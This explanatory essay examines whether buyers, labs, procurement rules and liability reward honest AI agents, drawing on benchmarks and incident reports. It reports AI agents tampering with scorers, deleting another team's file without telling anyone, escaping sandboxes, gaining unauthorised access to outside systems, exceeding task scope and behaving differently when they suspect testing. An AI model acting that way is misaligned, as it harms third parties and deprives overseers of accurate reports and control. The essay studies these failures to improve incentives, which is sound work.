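Public tests can reveal some of what buyers miss. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 safety benchmarks. One of them measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and never reported it, so the customer would have seen only the free space.

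| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, and both companies sell a lot. Anthropic has earned the most revenue on OpenRouter in nearly every week since 2024. This is consistent with buyers rewarding honest agents, but there are other explanations. Labs with more revenue can spend more on fixing faults, so commercial success could lead to honesty rather than result from it. Anthropic also earned the most on OpenRouter before it released Opus 5.5, when its models included Opus 5,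 which cheated more than three times as often. And open-weight models attract many users despite cheating more often, presumably because they are cheap.

The comparison can't establish a cause. The tracker has cheating rates for only 20 models from a handful of labs, which also differ in price, ability and reputation. With so few labs, any trait that the popular ones happen to share would appear to attract customers. The OpenRouter records that Zhang and colleagues analysed end in October, before the newest models in the table came out. Even comparing versions from one lab would be difficult, because the cheating rates are imprecise. For Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

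A model that rarely cheats isn't necessarily safe in other ways. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that two of Google's Gemini 4 models resisted prompt injection best. An attacker using fifteen different attacks had about a 2% chance of success against them, compared with 94% against an Nvidia model. A buyer who cared about both cheating and prompt injection would have to decide which mattered more.

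### Labs as selectors

Labs know far more about their models than customers do, and they can act before a model goes on sale. Anthropic, for example, tests whether agents leave their sandboxes, the isolated environments that limit which files and networks they can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how the company does this. Siren gives a model routine tasks in a sandbox with deliberate weaknesses, and places something outside it that would help the model finish.

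According to Help Net Security's report on the November 2026 launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. O'Rahilly and Kaviani say that recent Claude models still reach outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but go on to misbehave much less often. The 3.1% figure probably counts only agents that used what they found.

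Anthropic now runs Siren on new models before release and uses the results to decide what to fix. This is roughly what Boudry means by domestication, and it doesn't depend on customers leaving Mythos 5, though Anthropic may still have had customers in mind. Fewer sandbox escapes became a selling point, listed beside the model's new skills in the headline of Kovacs (2026), *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. Models often suspect that they are being tested, which weakens evidence from such tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic found in its own audit that this suspicion shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models.

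Some of the remedies are cheap and don't require a new model. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tried describing the sandbox and its rules to the agent, checking its actions with auto mode, and giving it a way to report weaknesses. These measures reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%, which would take a model from 25% of cases to 1%. A company that builds its own agents could use the same methods if it knew it had a problem.

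### Do incidents cost customers?

In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

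Anthropic had already disclosed more serious incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The evaluation software had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), also by Anthropic, reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of its task in nine of 43 runs of a separate UK test, with effects on real people and organisations.

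There is no public evidence that these reports drove customers away from Anthropic, but any loss would be hard to detect. A typical frontier model version on OpenRouter already loses nearly 6% of its share each week, so if a report drove away 2% of a leading version's users, the loss would be about what such a version normally loses in two or three days. A lab's total share is steadier, but new releases can change it substantially within weeks. Records of which companies renewed their contracts after reading the reports would be better evidence.

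Customers also had few reasons to leave. The incidents happened in tests or inside Anthropic, the people affected were mostly outsiders, and in the cyber tests the models ran without the safeguards that customers get. Changing supplier might not have helped, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

Late discovery makes customers even less likely to punish a fault. One of the four break-ins happened in January, and Anthropic found it only in August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that included this incident. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. After seven months, the version responsible for a fault has usually lost most of its market share already.

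Incidents can affect a lab even when it loses no sales. Anthropic, for example, gave up live internet access in its evaluations, which presumably makes some of them less realistic. Labs also sometimes act before customers do, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update.

### What does safety cost?

Safety is a competitive disadvantage only if it makes a product worse or more expensive for the buyer. In October 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot deliberately reduced its new open-weight model's hacking ability by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material and 33.3% for the previous model, K3. Moonshot therefore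 gave up about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

The model still scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra. On 3 December it led open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

This shows that a lab can make such a cut and still lead, but this cut was easy because most buyers have no use for a model that breaks into other people's software. Those who do could choose DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7% of the tasks. Kimi might also have led by more without the cut, and an index of ability doesn't measure sales.

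Customers may not have been the reason for the cut either. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links it to growing fears that AI could boost hacking, and Constantin notes that Moonshot was also under pressure from Washington. The cut helps protect outsiders, but Kimi's users were still exposed to prompt injection. In Gray Swan's tests, fifteen such attacks had a 64.7% chance of succeeding against Kimi K3.1 Pro.

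Other improvements help the buyer directly. Moonshot says the share of false claims in its stress test fell from 23.4% for K3 to 8.3% for the new model. Making fewer false claims makes a model more useful, so a lab that wants to sell a useful model already has a reason to pursue this kind of honesty.

Safeguards can also give a lab more customers. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong protections against misuse in biology and hacking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that these protections allow the company to sell Fable to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Both models also write up to 30% faster than version 5.1 and cost less, so customers can't see whether improving behaviour in the sandbox made the models slower or more expensive than they would otherwise have been.

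Delay is probably more expensive. By the main estimates from OpenRouter, each week a version falls behind the frontier lowers its relative share by about 5%. A lab that spent four extra weeks on safety work before every release, and so stayed four weeks behind, would sell about a fifth less. If customers couldn't see a benefit from the work, competition would push the lab to skip it.

### Public tests, procurement and liability

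An imperfect test can still help careful labs. In the example with $100 and $40 agents, suppose careful agents pass a public test 95% of the time and careless ones 30% of the time. About 76% of the agents that pass will then be careful, so buyers will pay up to about $86 for one. That covers the careful labs' cost of $80. But if careless labs train their models on similar tests and reach a 70% pass rate, only 58% of the agents that pass will be careful. Buyers will then pay about $75, and careful labs will lose money again.

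Gray Swan keeps its test items private to make this harder. It funds its public evaluations itself, though Faisal notes that it sells private ones to AI developers. According to InternetUA, co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" in which labs compete on safety as well as ability. Such a race would require buyers to use the results.

Procurement rules could make markets reward honest behaviour. Suppose governments and large companies refused to buy any agent that cheated in more than 10% of runs. In Gray Swan's results, the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would qualify, and the four open-weight models wouldn't. If these buyers made up a fifth of the market, failing to qualify would cost a lab about as much as staying four weeks behind the frontier. A lab that could qualify with less than four weeks' delay would therefore have a commercial reason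 to do so.

A procurement rule rewards safe and honest behaviour only if eligibility depends on how a model behaves. The House chairmen who investigated Chinese models recommended barring them from federal contract work. Such a rule may have other merits, but a Chinese lab couldn't make its models eligible by making them more honest.

Procurement protects outsiders less, because even a well-informed buyer may not care if an agent harms somebody else. Liability can give the buyer or the lab a reason to care. Suppose an agent does $10,000 of damage to another company, which has a 5% chance of tracing it. If a court awards only the cost of the damage, whoever is responsible expects to pay $500, and won't spend $2,000 to prevent the accident. The award would have to be $200,000 for the expected payment to equal the harm. Better records would also help. If they raised the chance of tracing the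 damage to 50%, the expected payment under an ordinary award would be $5,000, enough to justify spending $2,000 on prevention.

Incentives also depend on who is liable for harm the agent causes. The company using the agent has a reason to ask about cheating and sandbox escapes before it buys if it is liable, whereas a liable lab has a reason to change its training even if customers never ask.

Badly designed liability could make labs less willing to look for problems. Anthropic discovered the January break-in by searching its own transcripts, and then told the organisation affected. If every discovery led to large damages, a lab that searched less would pay less and appear safer. Lawmakers could reduce the damages for incidents that a lab finds and reports itself, and require labs to keep and search their records.
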